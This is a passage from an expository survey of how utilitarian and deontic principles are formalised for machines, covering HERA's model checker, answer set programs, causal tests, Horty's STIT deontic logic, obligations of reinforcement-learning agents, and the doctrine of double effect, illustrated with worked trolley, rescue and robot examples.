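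The utilitarian principle is a formula about the finished model. If cons(w) is the list of everything that happens or fails to happen under option w, then an option p is permissible if and only if

u(cons(p)) ≥ u(cons(w)) for every available option w

where the utility of a list is the sum of the utilities of its items. A model checker, which is a program that tests whether a formula is true in a given model, evaluates it. Throwing the switch makes c₁ true and c₂ false, for a total of −1 + 5 = 4. Refraining gives 1 − 5 = −4. Since 4 ≥ −4, the formula is true of throwing the switch and false of refraining, so HERA permits the first and forbids the second.

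The library also tests for but-for causation. The program checks that the supposed cause and its effect are both true, then sets the cause to false, leaves the other equations unchanged, and recalculates. If the effect becomes false, the first thing was a but-for cause of it. When the bystander throws the switch, a₁ and c₁ are both true, and setting a₁ to false makes c₁ false, so throwing the switch was a but-for cause of the one person's death.

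The but-for test gives a stranger answer in another of their examples. An overloaded boat will sink with four people aboard unless the crew throws the heaviest one into the sea. He dies if they throw him overboard or if the boat sinks, and the other three die only if it sinks. If the crew throws him overboard and the program then changes that action to false, the boat sinks and he drowns anyway, so by this test the crew's action did not cause his death. Lindner and Bentzen (2018), in *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative*, acknowledge the same weakness in the case of someone who shoots a man already dying of poison.

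This problem doesn't affect the utilitarian verdict, because its formula adds up the values of everything that is true under each option without testing for causation. If the heaviest man counts as 1 alive and −1 dead, and the others count as 3 alive and −3 dead, throwing him overboard gives −1 + 3 = 2 and refraining gives −1 − 3 = −4. His death lowers both totals by the same amount, so it doesn't affect the comparison. HERA needs the but-for test for other principles, such as double effect, which can permit harm as a side effect but not as a means.

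Lindner and colleagues also consider a robot that does not know in advance whether killing three people is right or whether baking them a cake is right. Three deaths are worth either 3 or −3, and a cake is worth either 1 or −1. The robot initially considers all four combinations equally likely and watches how people react. It assumes that people praise a good thing with probability 0.8 and a bad thing with probability 0.2, and the reverse for reprimands.

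| Cakes are | Deaths are | At first | After praise for a cake | After a reprimand for a death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bad | bad | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| good | bad | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| bad | good | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| good | good | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.16 |

The utilitarian principle permits baking in the two combinations where deaths are bad. The robot's confidence that baking is permissible is therefore 0.5 at first, still 0.5 after the praise, and 0.8 after the reprimand. Lindner and colleagues infer that utilitarians would find the praise less informative than followers of other principles do, but this follows from asking how likely each act is to be permissible. A robot that used only this confidence would have no preference between baking and killing after the praise. A utilitarian robot could instead calculate expected utility, and it would then prefer baking, because the praise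 raises the expected value of a cake from 0 to 0.6 and leaves that of three deaths at 0.

HERA's original models also don't represent individual people. The trolley model contains a single value of −5 rather than a separate value for each of the five people, which HERA's designers acknowledge as a limitation. Lindner and Bentzen's later model lists everyone involved and records whether each action or consequence affects them well or badly. It doesn't record by how much, because they built it for Kant's ethics, which doesn't require adding up benefits. A utilitarian version would have to combine the list of people with numerical values like JEREMY's.

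### A program for the three plans

Answer set programming, which Le and colleagues used inside their coordinating agents, is a popular language for such encodings. Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2020), in *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics*, explain that a program consists of rules with a head and a body. If everything in the body is true, the head is also true. A rule with no body is a fact, and a rule with no head is a constraint, which rules out any solution that makes its whole body true. A statement in the body may also have "not" in front of it, which means that the program can safely assume the statement is false.

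The following program chooses among the three plans from the first section, with their original numbers.

```
utility(a,1,10).  utility(a,2,10).  utility(a,3,1).
utility(b,1,6).   utility(b,2,6).   utility(b,3,6).
utility(c,1,9).   utility(c,2,7).   utility(c,3,4).
choose(a) :- not choose(b), not choose(c).
choose(b) :- not choose(a), not choose(c).
choose(c) :- not choose(a), not choose(b).
#maximize { U,I : choose(P), utility(P,I,U) }.
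```

The first three lines are facts. The first entry means that plan A is worth 10 to agent 1. The fourth line is a rule that the program chooses A if it chooses neither B nor C, and the next two lines are the corresponding rules for B and C.

Stable models resolve the apparent circularity of these rules. A stable model is a set of statements that exactly matches what the rules derive when everything outside the set is assumed false. Suppose the set contains `choose(a)` but not the other two choices. The fourth line then yields `choose(a)`, the fifth and sixth yield nothing, and the result matches the assumption. If the set contained both `choose(a)` and `choose(b)`, none of the three rules would apply and neither choice would follow. If it contained no choice, all three would follow. The program therefore has exactly three stable models, one for each plan.

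The last line adds up the utility U of each agent I under the chosen plan P and maximizes the sum. The solver returns plan A, which has the highest total, 21.

The braces in that line describe a set, which contains each item only once. The agent's number, I, keeps the two tens of plan A separate. Without it they would merge into one, the totals would become 11 for A, 6 for B and 20 for C, and the solver would choose C. The program would still run without any warning, but it would no longer be utilitarian.

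Replacing the last line with two others turns it into an egalitarian program.

```
worst(M) :- choose(P), M = #min { U : utility(P,I,U) }.
#maximize { M : worst(M) }.
```

The new rule finds the lowest utility under the chosen plan, and the solver now returns plan B, with a minimum of 6. The facts and the other rules stay the same. Merging equal utilities does not change the minimum.

A programmer can have the program derive utilities from causes instead of listing them as facts. In the hospital, one rule might be `disturbed(X) :- robot_passes(X), not deaf(X).` The program concludes that the robot will disturb Ben if it passes him and nothing indicates that he is deaf. If somebody adds the fact `deaf(ben)`, the program withdraws that conclusion and counts less harm from delivering the painkiller. In ordinary logic, adding information never invalidates a conclusion. Dyoub and colleagues consider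 the ability to withdraw conclusions a good reason to use answer set programming for ethics, where most rules have exceptions.

They also describe an answer set program that defines the good more carefully, by people's rights or by a set of values. The program gives three weights to each good or bad result of an event, then combines them into one number for each event and group of people, subtracting the bad from the good.

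### Keeping causes, values and principles apart

In 2017, Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia used answer set programming to build a framework from four types of model that depend on one another. One determines what happens, another traces what caused it, a third defines what is good, and the last defines what is right. For the first, they modified the Event Calculus, a logic that tracks which facts hold at each moment as events make them true or false.

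In the hospital example, the first model would derive that the robot enters the ward at two o'clock and that Ben wakes up. The second would identify the robot's decision as the cause of his waking, not an alarm that rang afterwards. The third would give his lost sleep a value of −1, and the last would apply a principle, such as act utilitarianism, to the results.

A researcher can therefore swap one principle for another without describing the hospital again. *Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics* (Sarmiento, Inoue and colleagues, 2022) lists the principles that Berreby and colleagues formalised in this way, including act utilitarianism, rule utilitarianism and the principle of least bad consequence, which forbids the action whose worst consequence is worse than any other action's. Of the three plans, act utilitarianism permits only plan A, while the principle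 of least bad consequence permits only the other two.

Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2019), in *Towards Ethical Machines Via Logic Programming*, object that the framework judges an action by one principle at a time and gives no final decision when principles conflict. The objection is fair if the machine is meant to settle such conflicts, but a designer who has already chosen utilitarianism needs only one principle. Dyoub and colleagues attribute another logic programming approach to Luís Moniz Pereira and Ari Saptawijaya, but criticise it because the programmer has to state the link between an action and its consequences by hand and write a new program for each case.

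Sarmiento and colleagues continue the work of Berreby and colleagues and argue that most systems in the field handle causation too crudely. Some define an action by its final result, so that "pull the lever" means "kill one person". Others compare the world before and after the action and attribute every change to it. If a hitman shoots one of the five people on the track before the trolley arrives, such a system also attributes that death to the bystander who pulled the lever.

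This matters less for act utilitarianism than they suggest. If the hitman fires whatever the bystander does, two people die if she throws the switch and five die if she doesn't. The shooting victim is counted in both totals and cancels out, as the heaviest man did on the boat. A utilitarian agent has to predict correctly what will happen under each option, but doesn't have to decide who is to blame. If an agent instead follows a principle that weighs the good and bad results of a single action on its own, it does have to work out which results to attribute to that action.

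Blame is harder to assign when two causes are each enough to produce the harm. In an example from Sarmiento and colleagues, a village gets its water from a lake, and its treatment plant cannot clean the water once pollution reaches a threshold. One factory makes loudspeakers and another makes life-saving medicines, and an automated agent runs each. Either factory's discharge is enough to reach the threshold, because the medicine factory's own treatment plant has broken down. If both start production at the same time, neither counts as a cause under the but-for test, since the village would have lost its water even if only one had started.

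Sarmiento and colleagues replace the but-for test with a version of Richard Wright's NESS test, which counts something as a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of conditions sufficient for the result. Each discharge passes this test when both factories start together. If the loudspeaker factory starts a few hours earlier, only its discharge counts as the cause, because the harm has already happened when the other factory's discharge arrives. They translated their definition into an answer set program and proved the translation sound and complete, so the program finds every cause that fits the definition and no others. The definition assumes that time passes in steps and that the outcome of every event is certain.

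The factory example also shows that causal attribution and utilitarian choice can give different answers. Suppose production at either factory has a utility of 3 and the village's loss of water has a utility of −10.

| | Medicine factory starts | Medicine factory waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Loudspeaker factory starts** | 6 − 10 = −4 | 3 − 10 = −7 |
| **Loudspeaker factory waits** | 3 − 10 = −7 | 0 |

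This is Regan's button problem again. If each agent expects the other to start, each maximizes total welfare by starting too, and the total is −4 when it could have been 0. An agent that counted against itself the full amount of any harm it caused, by the NESS test, would value starting at 3 − 10 = −7 and waiting at 0, so it would wait. Two such agents would reach 0. But if the other factory is going to start regardless, waiting lowers the total from −4 to −7, so even with a better account of causation, an agent still needs to predict what the other will do.

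### Utilities built from goals

All these encodings need a value for each outcome, and a list of values can become impractically long. An agent that might receive any combination of 20 items would have to value 1,048,576 bundles. A shorter method is for the agent to state its goals as logical formulas and give each a weight. The utility of an outcome is then the sum of the weights of the goals it satisfies.

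The two agents who traded X and Y earlier can express their utilities with three goals each.

| Goal | Agent 1's weight | Agent 2's weight |
|---|---|---|
| Hold X | 2 | 3 |
| Hold Y | 3 | 3 |
| Hold both X and Y | 2 | 2 |

Agent 1 gets 2 from X alone, 3 from Y alone, and 2 + 3 + 2 = 7 from both, as in the original table. The third goal's weight is how much more the items are worth together than separately. This weight is negative for items that can replace each other. If either of two train tickets is worth 5 and the second adds nothing, the goal of holding both has a weight of −5. Weighted goals can express any utilities over bundles if we start with the single items and correct for each larger combination, but the list is short only when few items affect each other's value. If none of the 20 items affects another's value, 20 goals are enough.

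Total welfare is then the sum of the weights of all goals the agents achieve, which an answer set solver can maximise directly. As with any sum of utilities, someone must first choose common units for the weights.

People often state desires with a condition attached, such as "if a patient has fallen, call a nurse". In the logic of "utilitarian desires", when the condition is true, the agent gains utility by fulfilling the desire and loses utility by violating it. The total across all its desires determines how the possible outcomes rank. Suppose a robot loses 6 units of utility for a late delivery when the delivery is urgent, and 4 for moving fast when a patient is in the corridor. If both conditions are true, it moves fast because that loses less utility. If it also loses 5 for moving fast near a frail patient, and learns that this patient is frail, the loss from moving fast rises to 9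 and it slows down.

Writing a desire as a gain or as a loss can change a robot's incentives. If the robot gains 4 units of utility by calling a nurse to a patient who has fallen, its utility is higher when someone falls than when nobody does. If it instead loses 4 by failing to call, a fall brings it no benefit. Both versions lead to the same behaviour once a patient has fallen, but a robot that could affect whether patients fall should have the loss version.

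Here "utilitarian" has the weaker sense used by economists, because the logic adds up the desires of a single agent. *Wat is a Joint Goal?* (Dastani and van der Torre, 2002) moves from one agent to several, who follow rules about beliefs and desires rather than using numbers. It shows that a group of these agents acts as if it were maximising the joint goals it achieves. This does not necessarily maximise total welfare, because without numbers the model cannot represent how much each agent gains from a goal.

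### What people still have to supply

A symbolic encoding lets people inspect the reasons for a decision. HERA's model checker reports which conditions of a principle an action meets or violates, and Lindner and colleagues' robot, IMMANUEL, turns the report into a spoken explanation. Someone who disagrees with the decision can find the equation or number that led to it.

Even a readable model can contain mistakes that go unnoticed. Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, give an example from Juno, their reimplementation of HERA. A smart home had to respond to a fire at night. It could switch on the lights, tell people to evacuate, or do both, and people could leave only if they could see. The designers gave the lights a value of −1, for the electricity, and people's safety a value of 10. They expected the home to do both, but they had programmed it with the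 principle of double effect, which ruled this out because the lights had a negative value and were a means to the escape. They could not at first agree on a remedy, but now lean towards treating the use of electricity as a separate result of the lights being on, so that it is no longer a means to the escape.

A utilitarian home would have turned on the lights and evacuated people from the start, for a total of 10 − 1 = 9, wherever in the causal chain the designers had put the −1. If they had forgotten to write that people need light to leave, however, evacuating in the dark would have scored 10, and the home would have left the lights off to save electricity.

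Dennis and Fisher distinguish between proving that a program applies its principles correctly and checking that they are the right principles. In one project, they and their colleagues built a robot that could step in when a person walked towards danger, with Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics as a test case. They used a model checker to go through every possible ranking of two or three tasks under each law. It confirmed that the robot would choose a task that broke the third law, which requires it to protect itself, only if every alternative broke a more important law. The same method could prove that a utilitarian program never picks an option with a lower total, but it could not prove that the values in that total, such as the −1 for the lights, are right.

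Even an accurate model may leave out what people care about. Sarmiento and colleagues imagine an agent deciding whether to make a vaccine compulsory. Its reasoning should change if many people are allergic to the vaccine, and change again if most of those people belong to one ethnic group. Adding the allergies to the model changes the agent's calculation, because allergic reactions lower total welfare. But even with perfect information, the agent would calculate the same total whichever group the allergic people belonged to, unless the designer gave unfairness a value of its own.

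The evidence for these systems consists mostly of worked cases. Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020), in *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, surveyed 49 papers on 48 ethical machines, including some that researchers had described in enough detail to build but had not built. Lindner and colleagues tested HERA's principles on three dilemmas and the choice between cake and death. They also report experiments with IMMANUEL which suggest that talking to the robot helps some people reflect on their own moral views, but this isn't evidence about the welfare that a robot's choices produce. According to the University of Edinburgh's *Machine Ethics Part II*, the HERA library is available on GitHub in Python and Prolog versions, so anyone can test further cases, though they will have to write the causal equations and choose the utilities themselves.

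## How does an obligation follow from utilities in deontic logic?

The programs in the last section select an option, but people who regulate a machine or work beside it usually want to know what it must do, may do and must not do. Deontic logic represents these as obligations, permissions and prohibitions. It can't treat "ought" like "necessarily", because whatever is necessary is true, while agents often fail to do what they ought to. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021), in *Algorithmic Ethics*, compare four statements about a self-driving car: it will change lanes, it can change lanes, it sees to it that it changes lanes, and it ought to change lanes. No two are equivalent. For example, a car that skids on a slippery patch may change lanes without seeing to it that it does.

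Deontic logicians had usually counted something as obligatory if it was true in every ideal world. In *Agency and deontic logic*, Horty (2001) argued that this describes how things ought to be, which is different from what a particular agent ought to do. His definition is based on what the agent can bring about and how good the possible futures are.

### Choices among possible futures

Horty built on a theory of agency by Nuel Belnap and colleagues, in which time is a tree of moments and a history is one complete branch. At any moment the past is settled, but several histories are still possible. An action is the set of histories that remain possible once the agent has taken it, and each history belongs to exactly one of the agent's available actions.

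Suppose an agent has $5 and can either keep it or bet it, double or nothing, on the toss of a coin. There are three histories.

| Action | What happens | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Gamble | The agent wins | 10 |
| Gamble | The agent loses | 0 |
| Keep the money | Nothing changes | 5 |

An agent sees to it that A if A is true in every history that its action leaves possible. An agent that keeps its $5 instead of gambling sees to it that it has $5. An agent that gambles and wins has not seen to it that it won, because the same action could have ended in a loss. A stricter version of the operator also requires that A could have been false, so no agent counts as seeing to it that the sun rises.

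### Dominance

One possible definition is that an agent ought to do whatever it does in all the best histories. In the table, the best history is worth 10 and the agent gambles in it, so this definition would oblige the agent to gamble. Bartha (2002), in *Agency and Deontic Logic*, a review of Horty's book, calls this result doubly strange because it doesn't depend on the odds. The agent would have to gamble even if it won only one toss in a thousand.

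Horty compares actions instead of single histories. With the other agents' actions held fixed, one action is at least as good as another if its worst possible history is at least as good as the other's best. It dominates the other action if this is true whatever the other agents do, and the reverse is not. An action is optimal if no available action dominates it. For an agent with a finite number of actions, the definition of obligation is then:

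an agent ought to see to it that A if and only if every optimal action guarantees A

Gambling gives a utility of 10 or 0 and keeping the money gives 5, so neither action dominates the other. Both are optimal, and the agent isn't obliged to do either. It is permitted to do either one, because an agent may do anything it isn't obliged to avoid.

*Session 10*, a set of course notes from Ruhr University Bochum, gives a case in which dominance does produce an obligation. Albert is competing for a medal. The result is worth 8 if he does his best and wins, 5 if he does his best but doesn't win, and 2 if he does only enough to get by. It ought to be the case that Albert wins, because he wins in the best history. But he has no obligation to see to it that he wins, because no action of his guarantees it. He ought to do his best, because even the worst result of doing so, 5, is better than 2.

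The obligations depend on what the values measure. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating dominates if the value of a history is the total of both agents' utilities, so each agent ought to cooperate. If the value is the row agent's own utility, defecting dominates, so that agent ought to defect. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, in *Generating Deontic Obligations From Utility-Maximizing Systems* (2022), acknowledge that Horty's logic and their own are called "utilitarian" only because they evaluate utilities. The obligations are utilitarian in the moral sense only if the designer uses total welfare as the value.

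### Duties of groups

A group's action consists of one action for each member, and it leaves possible only the histories that all of those actions leave possible. The definition of obligation stays the same, except that "the other agents" are now those outside the group.

In Regan's button example, the total utility is 10 if Whiff and Poof both push, 6 if neither does and 0 if only one does. Neither action dominates the other for Whiff or for Poof, so neither agent has an obligation either way. As a group, they have four joint actions and nobody outside the group to consider. Pushing together is better than the other three, so the pair ought to see to it that both push, even though neither has an individual obligation to push.

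Shea-Blymyer and Abbas added an obligation on the cars at a junction, as a group, to give one of them the right of way. If each car only had to avoid taking the right of way, all of them might wait forever.

Horty also studied a version he called orthodox, which judges an action by what the other agents actually do. Bartha reports Horty's proof that if a group's choice is optimal in this sense, each member's choice is too. But each member's choice can be optimal when the group's is not, as happens when neither Whiff nor Poof pushes.

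Two groups can also have conflicting duties, but only if they share a member, because otherwise each can do its part whatever the other does. Suppose robots A and C can each clean their own ward or stay idle, and robot B can go to either ward. If A and C both clean, total welfare is 10 wherever B goes. If only one of them cleans, the total is 5 if B joins it and 4 if B goes to the other ward. If neither cleans, the total is 0.

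A and B together do best if A cleans and B joins A. This yields 10 if C cleans and 5 if it doesn't, while sending B to C's ward would yield 10 and 4 respectively. For the same reason, B and C together ought to see to it that C cleans and B joins C. B can't be in both wards, so one pair must fail to meet its obligation. This failure does no harm if A and C both clean, because the total is then 10 wherever B goes.

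Barteld Kooi and Allard Tamminga worked out in 2008 when groups can face such conflicts. In their logic, each obligation holds in the interest of a particular group, which allows for more serious conflicts. In the prisoner's dilemma, the row agent ought to defect in its own interest, while the pair ought to see to it, in their common interest, that both cooperate.

Bartha had asked for something like this in his review. He objected that Horty gives each history a single value for everyone, so the logic can't represent a conflict between an individual's interest and the group's. He thought even the gambling case depends on this distinction. If the bookmaker who takes the bet also starts with $5 and his money counts equally, he and the gambler have $10 between them in every history, so even the best outcome of gambling is no better than keeping the money. The example works as a choice about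 the common good if, as Bartha suggests, we replace the bet with research that might give everyone cheap energy or cause a nuclear disaster.

A single value may also be hard to find within one organisation. Thomason (2016), in *The Formalization of Practical Reasoning*, describes a factory scheduler who must meet delivery dates, limit unfinished work, use the machines fully and avoid disruption. Sales staff and production managers would weight these goals differently, and Thomason doubts that any one utility function could reconcile them.

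### Proving what follows from an obligation

A program cannot examine every possible tree of histories, so it needs axioms and rules of inference. Yuko Murakami provided them for Horty's logic in 2004. According to *Proof Theory and Decision Procedures for Deontic STIT Logics* (2024), her system is sound and complete, meaning it proves exactly the formulas that are true in all of that logic's models. Konstantine Arkoudas, Selmer Bringsjord and Paul Bello mechanised a simplified version of the logic in 2005, so that software could determine whether some obligations follow from others. The 2024 paper develops automated procedures that also produce a certificate showing why a formula is valid or invalid.

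Under this definition, an agent can always do what it ought to, because an obligation exists only if some available action guarantees the result. It also can't have an obligation to see to it that A and another to see to it that not-A. These consequences are attractive, but others are odd. If a robot ought to deliver a painkiller, it also ought to see to it that it either delivers the painkiller or throws it away, because any action that guarantees the delivery also guarantees that one of the two happens.

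Shea-Blymyer and Abbas used the logic to examine Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of rules for self-driving cars from Intel's Mobileye division. One rule says that right of way "is given, not taken". They first wrote this as a duty to ensure that either the car stays where it is or everyone else has given way to it. But suppose the car is sliding on a wet road and can't stay where it is. If an agent ought to ensure A or B, and A is impossible, it ought to ensure B. The car would therefore have a duty to make everyone else give way, even though it can't control what they do. They rewrote the rule to say that a car must not proceed unless it has been granted the right of way.

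They found a more serious problem in the principle that a car is responsible only for accidents between itself and another car. Suppose a car suddenly crosses two lanes and startles another driver, who then hits a third car. The rules allow the first car to choose not to refrain from contributing to such an accident. In Horty's logic, refraining from refraining from an act is equivalent to doing it, so the rules in effect permit the car to help cause the accident.

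Acting badly can also release an agent from a duty. If someone ought to visit a sick relative today or tomorrow and does not go today, they should presumably go tomorrow. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas showed that this inference is valid if today's choice was optimal, but otherwise only in models that meet an extra condition. A bad choice leaves different histories possible than an optimal one would, and the best of them may not include a visit.

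### Checking the obligations of a car

To check whether a controller has a given obligation, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas represent the controller as an automaton, which consists of states, the actions available in each state, and the transitions those actions may cause. Each transition has a numerical weight. The value of a history might be the discounted sum of its weights, or the shortest time to collision at any point in the history. Their program then takes three steps.

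1. For each available action, calculate the highest and lowest values that a history starting with it can have.
2. Discard any action whose highest value is below the lowest value of another action.
3. Use a standard model checker to test whether every history that starts with one of the remaining actions satisfies the formula. If so, the agent has the obligation.

The second step can miss obligations that follow from Horty's definition, because it compares overall ranges without holding the other agents' actions fixed. For a selfish agent in the prisoner's dilemma, defecting yields between 1 and 5 and cooperating between 0 and 3. The ranges overlap, so the program would keep both actions, although defecting is better whatever the other agent does.

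The computation needed for a check grows roughly in proportion to the size of the automaton, but its upper limit doubles with each symbol added to the formula. If the obligation applies only under a condition about the next several steps, the computation also grows exponentially with the number of steps. The method is therefore practical for checking short rules on a moderately large controller, but much less practical for long rules.

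The program was tested on a published controller for a car that merges onto a highway, cruises and exits. In almost every state, the car had no obligation to avoid a collision, because another driver could hit it whatever it did. Adding the condition that no collision ever happens made no difference, since the car still couldn't guarantee this alone.

They then changed the automaton so that the other driver normally avoided collisions. A crash could now happen only if the car did not yield and the other driver was determined to be aggressive. When yielding had a high weight, it was the only optimal action, and the car had an obligation not to collide at the next step. When they changed the weights so that not yielding was also optimal, this obligation disappeared and the car had permission to drive aggressively. However, when polite driving had a high value, an ambulance with this controller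 no longer had permission to leave the highway early.

The experiment used one small controller, and the researchers chose the new weights to produce these effects. But it shows how a designer can change duties by changing the weights. It also shows that the logic sets a very high standard for having a duty. By that standard, a driver has no duty to avoid accidents because a stranger might crash into her, although we would normally say she has one.

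*A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety* (2020), an earlier version of this work, assumes that all agents collaborate towards a common goal. This assumption suits cars that follow the same safety rules, but not drivers who are each in a hurry.

### When no action dominates

When an agent must compare actions without probabilities, often none dominates. For example, ten miners are trapped in one of two shafts, and water is about to flood both. A rescuer who doesn't know which shaft they are in can block only one. Blocking the right shaft saves all ten, blocking the wrong one saves nobody, and leaving both open saves nine.

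| Action | Miners in shaft A | Miners in shaft B | Expected number saved at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block shaft A | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Block shaft B | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Leave both open | 9 | 9 | **9** |

If the miners are in shaft A, the best action is to block A, and if they are in B, it is to block B. In either case the rescuer ought to block a shaft, and she can work this out without knowing where the miners are. But acting on this conclusion means risking ten lives to save one more. *A Logic of Objective and Subjective Oughts (full paper with proofs)* (2019) addresses three of Horty's puzzles about knowledge and obligation by separating objective obligations from subjective ones, which depend on what the agent knows. If the rescuer compares the actions across both possible locations of the miners, she no longer has a duty to block a shaft. She has no duty to leave both open either, because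 no action dominates another.

In the miners example, expected value gives the agent an obligation to leave both shafts open, because doing so saves nine miners, while blocking either shaft saves five on average. *A Deontic Stit Logic Based on Beliefs and Expected Utility* (2021) defines obligation by expected value calculated from the agent's own beliefs. In *From Actions to Obligations*, Cignarale (2026) extends this approach to several agents with incomplete information, using a logic with a sound and complete set of axioms, and applies it to the miners example.

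These logics need a probability for everything that matters, including what other agents will do, and the resulting individual duties may conflict with the group's. Suppose Whiff and Poof each think the other is only 30% likely to push. Pushing then has an expected value of 3 and not pushing 4.2, so each ought not to push, though as a pair they still ought to see to it that both push. Under dominance they had no individual duties, so this conflict did not arise. A designer has to choose between dominance, which often gives no guidance, and expected utility, whose guidance is only as good as the agent's beliefs.

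### Finding the obligations of a trained agent

In their 2022 paper, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas use expected value to describe agents trained by reinforcement learning. Such an agent maximises a numerical reward, and its designer may not know what maximising that reward commits the agent to. In their logic, an action's quality is its expected value if the agent makes the best choices afterwards. The agent ought to see to it that A if every action of the highest quality guarantees A.

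In one of their examples, the first action leads to 10 or 5 with equal probability, for an expected value of 7.5. The second leads to a further choice between a certain 7 and a gamble worth 8 with probability 0.7 or 4 with probability 0.3. The gamble has an expected value of 6.8, so the agent would take the 7, which makes the second action worth 7. The agent therefore ought to take the first action. Neither action dominates the other, so Horty's definition would not require either.

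A formula in this logic can also contain a probability. A nurse robot can't guarantee that nobody will trip over it, but it can have a duty to keep the probability of an accident below 1%. This largely solves the problem with the highway controller, which had no duty to avoid collisions because it couldn't guarantee that none would happen.

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas proved that when a history's value is its discounted sum of rewards, the best actions in the logic are those that maximise the agent's expected discounted reward in a Markov decision process. To test for an obligation, their program finds these actions with value iteration, a standard method for solving such processes, and passes each one to a model checker. The obligations it finds are what the agent's best actions guarantee, so a robot given no reward for a patient's comfort may well have no obligation to make the patient comfortable.

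The program can test any formula, but there can be more than 100,000 short ones, and most are trivial. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas therefore added a search that learns from a person's ratings which obligations that person finds interesting. They tested it with four computer science graduate students and a small grid world in which an agent had to reach a goal without falling off a cliff. Each move succeeded 70% of the time and otherwise went in one of the other three directions. Each student rated 10 random obligations from 0 to 100, then 20 more during the search. The last test mixed 10 obligations from the search with 10 random ones.

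The obligations from the search scored 66 on average and the random ones 13. One obligation from the search was to have more than a 60% chance of reaching the goal, while a typical random one concerned a square that the agent could never enter. The search was much worse at telling interesting obligations apart, since its predictions had a correlation of 0.77 with the ratings overall but only 0.16 among the obligations it had selected. The pilot had four participants and used a grid world with no ethical content, so it mainly shows that the tool can filter out trivial formulas. It does not show that a designer could use the tool to discover a harmful obligation in a real robot, like that of the paper's hypothetical nurse robot, which sometimes speeds away from a patient it has just helped.

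A designer who finds such an obligation can change the rewards and check again. In *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Makarova and Abbas (2025) instead let the designer state an obligation first, and the agent then maximises utility while meeting it. They prove that their method reaches a local maximum, so a better policy that also meets the obligation may still exist.

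## How are welfare and fixed rules combined in one agent?

Makarova and Abbas impose obligations on their agents as side constraints, which remove options before an agent compares how much welfare each remaining option would produce. A designer can instead treat a rule as a penalty, so that breaking it lowers an option's total score but leaves the option available. Other principles, such as double effect, depend on how an option produces its welfare, particularly on whether it uses harm as a means.

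### The switch and the footbridge

*Moral Permissibility of Action Plans* (Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel, 2019) compares several principles on two trolley problems. The first is the bystander at the switch, described earlier. In the second, the only way to save the five is to push a big man off a footbridge onto the track, which stops the trolley and kills him. As before, each survivor counts as 1 and each death as −1, so in both cases acting totals 4 and doing nothing totals −4. The acts themselves also have values, 0 for throwing the switch and −1 for pushing the man.

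| Principle | Throwing the switch | Pushing the man |
|---|---|---|
| Produce the greatest total welfare | Required | Required |
| Do nothing that is bad in itself | Permitted | Forbidden |
| Double effect | Permitted | Forbidden |
| Cause no harm | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Leave no harm that another plan would prevent | Forbidden | Forbidden |

The last principle comes from Asimov's first law of robotics. It forbids both acting and doing nothing, because each option leaves a death that the other would have prevented. An agent that treats this principle as a side constraint has no options left and needs a further instruction. An agent that instead applies a penalty for violating it can still choose, because some option always has the highest total.

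The utilitarian principle in the table leaves out the −1 for pushing, since it adds up only what is true at the end. If the designer subtracts it as a penalty, pushing still scores higher, 3 to −4. Only a penalty above 8 would prevent it. With n people on the track, pushing is better by 2n − 2 before any penalty, so a penalty of 100 stops the agent from pushing a man to save 50 people, but not to save 52. A side constraint would stop it however many people were on the track. Many people who accept the constraint for five lives would reject it for a million, and a penalty lets the designer set how many lives must be at stake before the agent pushes.

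The two designs also differ when other agents may break the rule. Suppose a robot could push one man to stop two other robots from each pushing somebody. If the designer subtracts 100 for every push, whoever does it, the robot should push, because that subtracts 100 instead of 200. The philosopher Robert Nozick introduced the term "side constraint" for a limit on what each agent may do itself. Under such a constraint, the robot must not push.

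### Double effect as a formula

The doctrine of double effect comes from Catholic theology and applies to acts with both good and bad results. In Dennis and Fisher's program Juno, an action is permissible if it meets five conditions.

1. The action itself does not have a negative value.
2. None of its intended consequences has a negative value.
3. At least one intended consequence has a positive value.
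4. Nothing with a negative value is a means to something with a positive value.
5. The values of all the consequences add up to more than zero.

The program tests the fourth condition with HERA's but-for test. It sets the bad consequence to false and checks whether the good one disappears. When the bystander throws the switch, the five would survive even if the one person didn't die, so his death is not a means. On the footbridge, the five survive only because the man is lying on the track.

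This result depends on how the designer describes the case. Lindner and colleagues use a single value, "dead on the track", for what happens to the man. If a designer used one variable for his being on the track and another for his death, the program could set his death to false while leaving him on the track. The five would still survive, so his death would no longer count as a means. The push would then be forbidden only if the designer had also assigned the push itself a negative value.

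The smart home that would not evacuate people in the dark failed the fourth condition. In Dennis and Fisher's simplified model, it also fails the second because it intends the lights to be on. They favour attaching the cost to the electricity used, which would fix both faults.

The fifth condition of double effect depends on where the designer puts zero. If each death counts as −1 and survival counts as 0, throwing the switch totals −1 and fails, although doing nothing totals −5. A utilitarian comparison of the two options doesn't depend on where zero is. The fifth condition also doesn't require the best total, so an act worth 1 can pass when another permissible act is worth 10. A utilitarian designer can therefore use double effect as a side constraint and let the agent maximise welfare among the options that pass.

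Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, define a means differently. Their program removes every statement about the people and things involved in the harm and checks whether the good result still follows. In the footbridge case, removing the man leaves nothing to stop the trolley, so his death counts as a means even if the model describes his position separately. In the switch case, removing the person on the side track makes no difference to the others. They admit that the definition works less well when the harm and the benefit involve the same object.

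They tested this on versions with two people to save instead of five. Their theorem prover approved the switch and rejected the push, and no step took much more than a second. Each model contained fewer than 40 formulas, and larger ones may be much slower because no general method can settle every question in a logic this expressive. The program cannot handle uncertainty. It also omits the condition that the agent would rather not have to act at all, which they consider part of the doctrine.

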